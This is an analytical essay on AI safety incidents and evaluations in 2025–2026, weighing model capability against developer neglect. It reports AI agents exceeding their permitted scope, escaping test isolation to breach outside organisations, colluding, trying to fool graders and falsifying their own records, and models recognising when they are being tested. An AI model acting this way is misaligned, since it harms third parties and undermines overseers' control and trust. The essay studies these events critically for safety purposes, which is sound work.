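Zero Energy also comes close to testing whether a good precaution becomes less effective as models improve, because every model faced the same defences. Those defences were serious, though they protected a simulated company rather than an AI developer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a security company helped to build the network, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design, and that nobody had planted a way in. The network's protections included encrypted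 or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators.

These defences stopped Sol every time but never stopped GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also broke through in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Within two generations of models, the same precautions went from fully effective to ineffective, as the capability view predicts.

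The precautions were incomplete, however. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and no human or AI defender was watching for intruders. Zero Energy therefore shows that one level of precaution stopped being enough, but a defence without these gaps might have stopped Astra too. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

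### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI had already compared models under less controlled conditions, though it had not meant to test their conduct. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had given the models real internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

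The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) objects that 17 against two is "a count, not a rate". AISI gives the number of runs, however, so we can calculate a rough rate. Mythos 5 acted without authority in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

But the rates are less informative than they seem. In some runs, AISI set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI does not present the figures as a comparison of the two models, and they would not support one.

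Anthropic later made a better comparison by restarting the most serious run from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. Such a wide gap from the same starting point suggests that the models differ in tendency as well as skill. However, the transcript came from Mythos 5's run, so the other models were continuing a plan they might never have formed.

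Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

### Different precautions with similar capability

In the cleanest comparison of precautions, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to AISI's standard instructions to Astra, which named the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. The new sentence was "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it.

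Adding the sentence was an ordinary precaution that required no technical skill, and it removed more than four fifths of the attacks. This is good evidence for the neglect view, at least for this model and this danger. The remaining 8% attack rate would still be alarming in regular use, since an operator running 100 such tasks a day could expect about eight attacks. AISI also had reason to think these scenarios were unusually tempting, so the instruction might be more or less effective in others. It also works only if the model obeys it, whereas cutting a cable works whether or not the model obeys.

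For its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, AISI also tested the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time staff needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Staff still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

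Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the protection measures as varying "wildly". The variation between companies supports the neglect view, because developers with weaker safeguards could presumably copy some of what those with stronger ones do. The improvement over time also supports it, because safeguards became harder to defeat between those generations even though the models became more capable.

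But these were not controlled experiments. The models differed in design and ability as well as in safeguards, so care may not explain all of the difference. A 40-fold gain is also small in absolute terms, since it turns ten minutes into less than seven hours, and a determined criminal could spend that long. Two months later, AISI introduced an automated technique that finds general bypasses even for the best-defended systems, so the hours that human testers need may overstate the protection. Most importantly, the testers were people trying to misuse a model, whereas the strong capability view concerns a model that defeats safeguards on its own initiative, which mostly requires different safeguards to prevent.

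AISI also tested whether developers of biological models that anyone can download and modify could make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 it reported that this was effective, but "not necessarily durable" once somebody trained the model further. A developer's precautions can therefore lose their effect after release through no fault of the developer.

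### Known failures and unknown ones

AI systems may also take some of the precautions themselves. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors (August 2026) assigned AI research agents to work on ten known failures in AI models, and the agents mitigated all ten. If this generalises, more capable models would help more with safety, and the benefit of precaution might grow with capability instead of shrinking.

Ten successes out of ten are limited evidence, even about known failures. If the ten were a random sample of failures, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But they were not a random sample. Someone had already noticed each failure, described it and found a way to measure whether it had gone away, which for some problems is most of the effort of solving them. Once there is a score, an agent can try one change after another until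 the score improves.

Researchers cannot score a fix for a failure they don't know about. A developer may not know that the model misbehaves in a certain situation, or may test for the misbehaviour in a way that the model recognises. A fix for a known failure can also suppress the symptom that researchers measure but leave the cause, which can produce a different symptom later. The success of the automated researchers therefore provides little evidence about the unforeseen failures that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

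AISI's simulations have a similar limit. Souly and colleagues designed them after real incidents had shown that models might attack outsiders, and without those incidents AISI might not have thought to test Astra for this behaviour. They think the method can be scaled up. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, AISI calls spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models "an urgent and open technical question".

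### Capability without the expected harm

A model can do very well in tests without making its users more dangerous. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in an announcement that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Hong and co-authors (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with AI help and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

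Because the groups were randomised, this is one of the few experiments here in which a difference between them could be attributed to AI help alone. It found no such difference, and the obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill as well as information. This explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. It also means that knowledge tests may overstate ability in the product of ability and failed safeguards.

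The main weakness is that so few people succeeded. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and the percentages amount to about four people with AI help and five without. With numbers that small, AI help could have doubled the chance of success or halved it. In its announcement, which drew on AISI's testing, the department said that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the tasks, or the help, were quite different.

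Hong and co-authors also used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those of late 2026. No comparable trial with newer models seems to have appeared. The result is a good reason not to infer harm directly from test scores, but it can't reliably be used to estimate what today's models would add.

### How people respond to near misses and to falling behind

The neglect view also includes claims about people, some of which psychologists have tested. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had participants judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only because a problem the manager had left unsolved did no damage by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the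 one whose mission failed.

In another of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through weather that could destroy it. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely took the risk more often, even though the danger had not changed. This is an experimental counterpart to the normalisation of deviance, and it shows that a person deciding alone, with the odds clearly stated, can make the same mistake without schedule pressure, hierarchy or concealment.

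In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people relax after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful if they see it as one that almost happened. This is encouraging for the neglect view's remedies, because an organisation can choose how it reports near misses.

These studies used invented missions and individual participants, whereas an AI company makes decisions through teams and managers who can challenge one another. The hazards in the studies also stayed the same between decisions. With AI, a good safety record can mislead even people who read it correctly, because it comes from weaker models. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement may have been right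 at the time, but AISI was wrong to keep relying on it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also reports that human participants in an AI race game developed AI unsafely when they fell behind. This suggests that people respond to their position in a race at least roughly as Armstrong's model predicts. The experiment cannot show how strongly the managers of a frontier developer respond, because players risk only their winnings, while managers may fear a real disaster or have far more to gain.

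### Changing capability and precaution together

To measure whether precautions work less well against more capable systems, researchers would have to vary both capability and precautions in the same experiment. They could give the same tempting tasks to several models of known and increasing ability, with no precautions, weak ones and strong ones, and compare how much of the harm each precaution prevented with each model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a frontier developer's full set of safeguards.

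AISI's test of the extra sentence covers half of a very small version of this experiment, because it gives Astra's attack rates with and without the sentence but not both rates for Sol. If, hypothetically, the sentence had cut Sol's attacks from 10% of runs to 0.5%, it would have removed 95% of Sol's attacks but only 84% of Astra's. That would suggest that precaution was losing its effect. Yet the sentence would also have prevented far more attacks by Astra, 44 per 100 runs compared with 9.5 by Sol. Researchers would have to report both measures, because a precaution can prevent more attacks even as it stops a smaller share of them.

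They would also need many more runs. With four attacks in 49 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

The closest experiment is a follow-up to the July runs, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 statements or hints that the stranger was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm. They did the same with six other models.

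With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the harm when asked, so a lack of understanding cannot be the whole explanation. Marcus's complaint that models lack common sense fits these results only if common sense includes acting on what one knows.

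Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It is one of the newest, so the results do not show warnings steadily losing their effect as models improve. However, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. If so, the apparent benefit of the warnings is partly due to that suspicion.

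The study also falls short of the missing experiment in two ways. First, it did not order the models by ability, and they also differ in training. Second, the precaution it varied was a warning, which is among the weakest because it depends entirely on the model's cooperation. It did not vary filters, isolation or monitoring, which are meant to work even when the model does not cooperate.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their work because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. This is a serious obstacle to any such experiment. If more capable models are better at spotting tests and behave well when they spot one, precautions will seem more effective on them than they really are. Researchers could avoid the problem by using real systems, but they would then risk real attacks.

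Tests of pure ability suffer less from this, as long as the models perform as well as they can. AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation inside the network and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. If AISI ran Sol, Astra and their successors against both the old and new versions, it could see whether better defences bring a lasting gain or only delay each new model by a few months.

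## Case reports of AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Incidents that reached real systems can partly substitute for the missing experiment if we consider how each would have gone with an older model and with a sound set-up. If an older model would not have done the same thing in the same set-up, the growth in capability mattered. If the same model would not have done it in a sound set-up, the lapse in precautions mattered. Both can be true of one incident, and often will be when the two causes multiply each other's effects.

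Here, an "older" model is one from a generation or two back, and a "sound" set-up is one whose precautions the developer already knew about and could have afforded. Without these limits the answers would be trivial, because no model from 2019 could have broken into a company's network, nor could any model running on a computer with no network connection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, including the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it relied on isolation to contain them. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some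 private data.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

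Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce passing answers without doing the work. OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts, but the agents believed that one would read theirs and disqualify them. METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed grader worked.

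Most of the evidence of neglect comes from OpenAI's own report. On 8 May, an agent given an impossible task tried and failed to break out during a training run. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were leaving one another messages, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

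On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings, which seems fair.

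Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realized the agents were its own on 20 July, after a separate alert the day before. This was nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet.

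OpenAI was mainly responsible, since it ran the test and owned the environment. Others also contributed. The supplier of the internal service had sold software with unknown flaws, the benchmark's creators had included impossible tasks, and Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

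OpenAI lacked several ordinary precautions. Many agents shared one login to the internal service. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding tools and largely left out research runs. Responders had no clear rules for when strange behaviour should stop a test, and no quick way to stop one everywhere. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and had restarted testing two days after the alert of 5 July, so another alert would have helped only if staff had responded by stopping for longer. Under the new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

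The repair of early July is the strongest evidence in this case for the capability view. OpenAI had found a flaw, fixed it and reported it to the supplier. METR dates the earliest agents in its sample to about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI records that agents were back on the internet at 00:06 the next morning. They had found another, previously unknown flaw in the same service. A developer that fixes one flaw at a time would not keep up with agents that find new ones that quickly. However, OpenAI had left the service in place, which gave agents a possible way out, and removed it from that environment only after the attack. It could have done so earlier, though this would have set back its research somewhat.

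### What other models and other safeguards would have done

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol, according to METR. METR does not say how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started, so those shares do not show that the research model was more dangerous. The two models were of comparable scale, and the clearest difference between them was the research model's training in persistence and collaboration, which affects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

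OpenAI later found that some training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems they were meant to leave alone, and that such probing became more common as one run went on. OpenAI might have caught this training fault by examining the runs. An older, less persistent model would probably have stopped sooner, but nobody has published a rerun with an older model.

On the second question, OpenAI reports its own experiment. Models compromised outside infrastructure less than 1% as often with the instructions and software that surround its public coding product as with the lighter instructions it uses for research. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It may not have been the model that led the attack, since OpenAI told METR that its researchers could no longer use that model.

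A hundredfold improvement in safeguards may also be too little when agents can share what they find. Suppose that OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and that each has an independent 1% chance of finding a way out and telling the others. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 86%. The real attack required several discoveries in a row, so safeguards might have done better than this example suggests. But product safeguards could not have been the main defence, because OpenAI had removed them to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and someone willing to stop the test.

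Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading companies' models, they refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so it used a model that anyone can download instead. This shows a drawback of refusal training that cannot tell defenders from attackers, though Hugging Face did not argue against refusal training itself.

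### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

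Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using. Neither company had properly checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran or read enough of the transcripts afterwards. The instructions also did not say where the models could look. In AISI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence about scope had cut the attacks by more than four fifths, and Anthropic thinks that clear instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

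The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations within three days. It said that it and Irregular were jointly at fault, but that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which the company's first search missed. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

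Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found misbehavior in six, or about one in 23,500. That total includes runs in which the models had no chance to misbehave. A more useful rate would count only runs in which a machine was really online and the model had trouble reaching its intended target, and it could be far higher.

Of the three models in the first report, the newest behaved best. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, realised that its target was real and stopped of its own accord, though only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three isolated incidents, but they do count against the claim that a more capable model is always more dangerous.

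These attacks also needed only basic techniques, so a somewhat older model could have carried them out, though it is unclear how much older. Anthropic began testing models' ability to attack computers in February 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its earliest known incident came 11 months later. If some machines were online throughout 2025 without incident, earlier models were probably too weak to carry out such attacks. But the lack of incidents in 2025 isn't evidence of this if the machines went online only in 2026. Anthropic and Irregular could help settle the question by publishing when the machines first went online and which models used them.

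### One contractor and several developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests run by Irregular. Google also had an incident in Irregular's tests. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular stressed that none of the incidents was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That makes the models sound less alarming, but it raises more concern about how the testers ran the tests.

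The contractor Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had found "a few interactions" in which internet access was "unintentionally made available". It also argued that models need internet access if testers are to measure their skills fully, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Security experts were unimpressed by Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the account added nothing to what the developers had disclosed and did not give the total number of incidents.

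The failures at these companies were not independent, because the companies relied on one contractor, much as the backup devices in the earlier example all stood in the room that caught fire. It would therefore be wrong to count them as separate cases of neglect, or to conclude that good organisation makes little difference because companies with different cultures failed in the same way. The failures are better evidence about the models. Systems that different developers had trained in different ways took advantage of the same kind of opening, so the tendency is not peculiar to one company.

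In a post about its own security, METR (2026) wrote that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. AISI found unauthorised actions in its July runs, in which it had deliberately given models internet access. METR may have had better controls, or its tests may have given models less reason to attack anyone. METR had promised a fuller account, and without one the comparison is only suggestive.

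### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agents had accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to that attack, and Anthropic had taken three days to notify the organisations its models had breached.

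The delay is evidence of how OpenAI acted after the event, but almost none of why the access occurred. A model's abilities do not determine how soon a company contacts a government, although tangled logs can make it harder to establish what happened. The timing was still awkward for OpenAI, which had promised on 26 August, in its report on the Hugging Face attack, to settle who decides when to notify affected parties. The Australian government learned of the access 15 days after that promise.

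### Grok and its rivals

The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, allows a more direct comparison between developers with similar technology. From late December 2025 into January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That figure depends on what the group counted as sexualised.

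Other large developers had image models of comparable quality, but no incident on this scale came to light at any of them. After xAI announced restrictions, Reuters reporters sent nearly identical requests to several chatbots. Grok still complied in most cases, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused. However, WIRED had reported in December that users were getting Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

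The Grok episode supports the neglect view more clearly than any of the break-ins. Software for making fake nude images had existed for years, so the harm did not depend on a new ability, and competitors were already using safeguards that xAI could have copied. The comparison with competitors is weakened by the fact that Grok posted its images where anyone could count them, while most images made with other chatbots stay private. And because people were deliberately misusing Grok, the episode has little bearing on whether a developer could keep control of a system that acts on its own initiative.

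### Answers to the two questions

| Incident | Would an older model have done it in the same set-up? | Would the same model have done it in a sound set-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably not to the same extent. Weak evidence: nobody has published a rerun with an older model | Probably not. Moderate evidence: OpenAI's preliminary tests and its missed warnings, but one repair failed within hours |
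| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, if only a few months older; unknown for models from 2025. Moderate evidence | Probably not. Fairly strong evidence: the machines were already online, and the attacks were basic |
| Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | Unknown | Probably not. Weak evidence: mostly short statements from the companies involved |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown; the clearest lapse was the delay in telling the government |
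| Grok images | Yes. Strong evidence: such software was years old | Probably not on that scale. Fairly strong evidence: rivals refused similar requests |

The answers in the last column are firmer, partly because of what companies choose to investigate. After an incident, a developer looks for something it can repair, such as a network or a monitoring system. It has less reason to find out whether last year's model would have behaved better. Developers could fairly easily test this by running older models in a sealed copy of the faulty environment. Until somebody does, case reports will make neglect look better supported as a cause than capability simply because more people have looked for it.

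### Old lapses and new models

On the neglect reading, these were ordinary mistakes with known remedies. Nobody checked a connection, many agents shared a login, and staff who saw a warning decided it could wait. The 64 days between the first failed attempt to break out, on 8 May, and the attack on Hugging Face look like the incubation period Turner described. The decision on 27 June resembles Vaughan's account even more closely, because the responders had worked out what the agents were doing and still judged it acceptable. OpenAI writes that the fundamentals of security "remain as vital as ever" and names isolation, strong authentication and giving each program only the access it needs, all of which were standard advice long before these models existed.

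On the capability reading, the mistakes were ordinary and had been harmless until models could exploit them. Companies had presumably tolerated shared logins and unchecked connections for years. OpenAI says that it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and that agents may now find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. If so, the standard of care rises with each generation of models, and at some point no organisation may be able to meet it.

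This second argument is weakest in its claim that the lapses were old. The claim is plausible, but none of the companies has shown when its lapses began. OpenAI's earliest record of an agent writing an unexpected file to the shared service is from 20 April 2026, in a copy of the service that OpenAI has since replaced. Anthropic has not established that its machines were online in 2025.

Even if the lapses were old, capability would explain only why they became dangerous when they did. A developer that knows its models are getting better at breaking into computers and does not recheck its security has been neglectful. AISI admitted to such neglect in its own runs. Capability still matters, however, because rechecking helps only if the people doing it can find the flaws before the models do. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders had just inspected the shared service and still missed a flaw that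 agents found almost immediately.

None of these reports describes a developer that took every known precaution and still failed, or one that took them all and succeeded against OpenAI's research model. The incidents show that dangerous abilities are present and that precautions fail in practice, so both of the factors being multiplied are larger than an optimist might have hoped in 2025. They provide much less evidence about whether a careful developer's advantage shrinks as models improve.

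### How incident databases record causes

Databases might help if they recorded causes consistently, but their existing categories are poorly suited to this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes AI-written summaries in its public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to the "malfunction" of Anthropic's models, caused by misconfigured test environments. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which covers some of the same events, attributes the access to the models' "use".

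Anthropic would probably reject "malfunction", since it thinks its models did roughly what it had asked. The OECD notes that the entries do not represent its official views. Neither label distinguishes what a model could do from what its developer failed to do. Researchers at MIT classify incidents by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. Under that scheme, the break-ins during testing would mostly count as unintended events before release, whether the danger came from the models' capabilities or the developer's neglect.

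Case reports would be more useful if they also recorded which known precaution was missing and whether earlier models had worked under the same conditions without harm. Developers would have to supply the information about earlier models, because outsiders cannot see the runs that caused no harm.

### Who investigates, and what goes unrecorded

The companies largely investigated themselves. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, but OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions in advance. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the starting date as 26 June but says that nearly all of its material came from 7 July or later. The warnings in May, the quality of OpenAI's response and the effectiveness of its safeguards were out of scope. Nearly everything known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because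 they are embarrassing, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they are complete.

OpenAI's emphasis on the attack's rarity also deserves some scepticism. It describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But its own chronology shows that agents had been meeting impossible tasks, trying to get out and leaving one another notes since May. The combination recurred in the same environment for two months, so it was not very rare there.

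METR was open about its constraints. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside scrutiny, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements while drafting. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

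The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. So they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

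After the attack, METR called for independent investigations that reach the root cause. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it, which could take weeks or months. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a step in this direction in October 2026. Six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, and METR may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

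Hindsight makes the lapses look more obvious than they were, because people now know which alert came before the attack on Hugging Face. The responders on 27 June knew that agents in a hacking test were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to get into other parts of the network, but they did not know where this would lead. Letting the test continue was a reasonable mistake if alerts like that one had nearly always been harmless, but a bad one if such alerts were rare. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge the decision fairly.

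Harmless lapses leave even less evidence. If a connection is left open during a test but the model never looks for it, no one is harmed and usually no one reports it. A developer that never searches its records appears to have a clean history, so Anthropic, which searched its own, looks worse by comparison. Its fourth incident came to light partly because the company was preparing to show its transcripts to someone else.

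None of these events was a catastrophe. Companies lost data and credentials and had to rebuild systems, and the Grok images hurt many of the people they depicted, but in every case people could still stop what was happening. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to deceive the automated grader but made little effort to deceive human reviewers. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about systems that would try to deceive people too. A developer that lost control of such a system might not find out until it was too late to investigate.

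## Audits of developers' safety plans and spending

Two groups have scored developers' published safety plans, company by company. Incident reports describe a developer's mistakes after they have caused harm, but plans can be audited before anything goes wrong. These audits come closer than anything else to measuring neglect directly, although both also measure other things.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

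Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how developers manage risk. They took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it addressed the subject as well as possible. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more checked all 780 scores.

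Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

The 54% matters more to the dispute than the ranking does. Copying a competitor's published policy takes about as little effort as planning ever will, so a company that has not done so can hardly claim that a better plan was out of reach. The median company falls 82 points short of a perfect score. At least one competitor already has provisions worth 36 of those points, or 44% of the shortfall. Nobody has the rest. The proportions differ a good deal between the four headings:

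| Part of the framework | Median company | Best provisions combined | Share of the median shortfall that copying would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysis | 17% | 39% | 27% |

The governance gap is the clearest example of neglect, because no company needs a scientific discovery to appoint an executive responsible for risk or to let internal auditors check its decisions. The median score for having such an executive was 0%, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, although such a promise takes little effort to write.

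Analysis is harder to copy because even the best companies do it badly, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. The same may be true of measures against loss of control, for which the median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, mainly for describing what its safeguards should achieve rather than how it would achieve it. If the capability view is right, careful and careless companies should all do badly here, and they do. But companies that had never seriously tried would also do badly, so the scores are consistent with both explanations.

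The 54% is probably a little too high. It takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so generous judgements are more likely to raise it than harsh ones are to lower it. Some provisions would also be hard for other companies to adopt. Amazon, a cloud computing company, has the best score for protecting models from theft (74%) because it describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages. The auditors also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

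### A risk tolerance without a probability

Criteria from nuclear power and aviation do not always suit AI. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability combined with a severity, but none does. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

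An aviation regulator can demand a probability of failure because aircraft fly often enough for failure rates to be measured. An AI developer would mostly have to guess, and a confident guess could earn it a better score without making anyone safer. NASA's managers estimated the space shuttle's failure rate, and their estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand, if the shuttle's final record is a fair guide.

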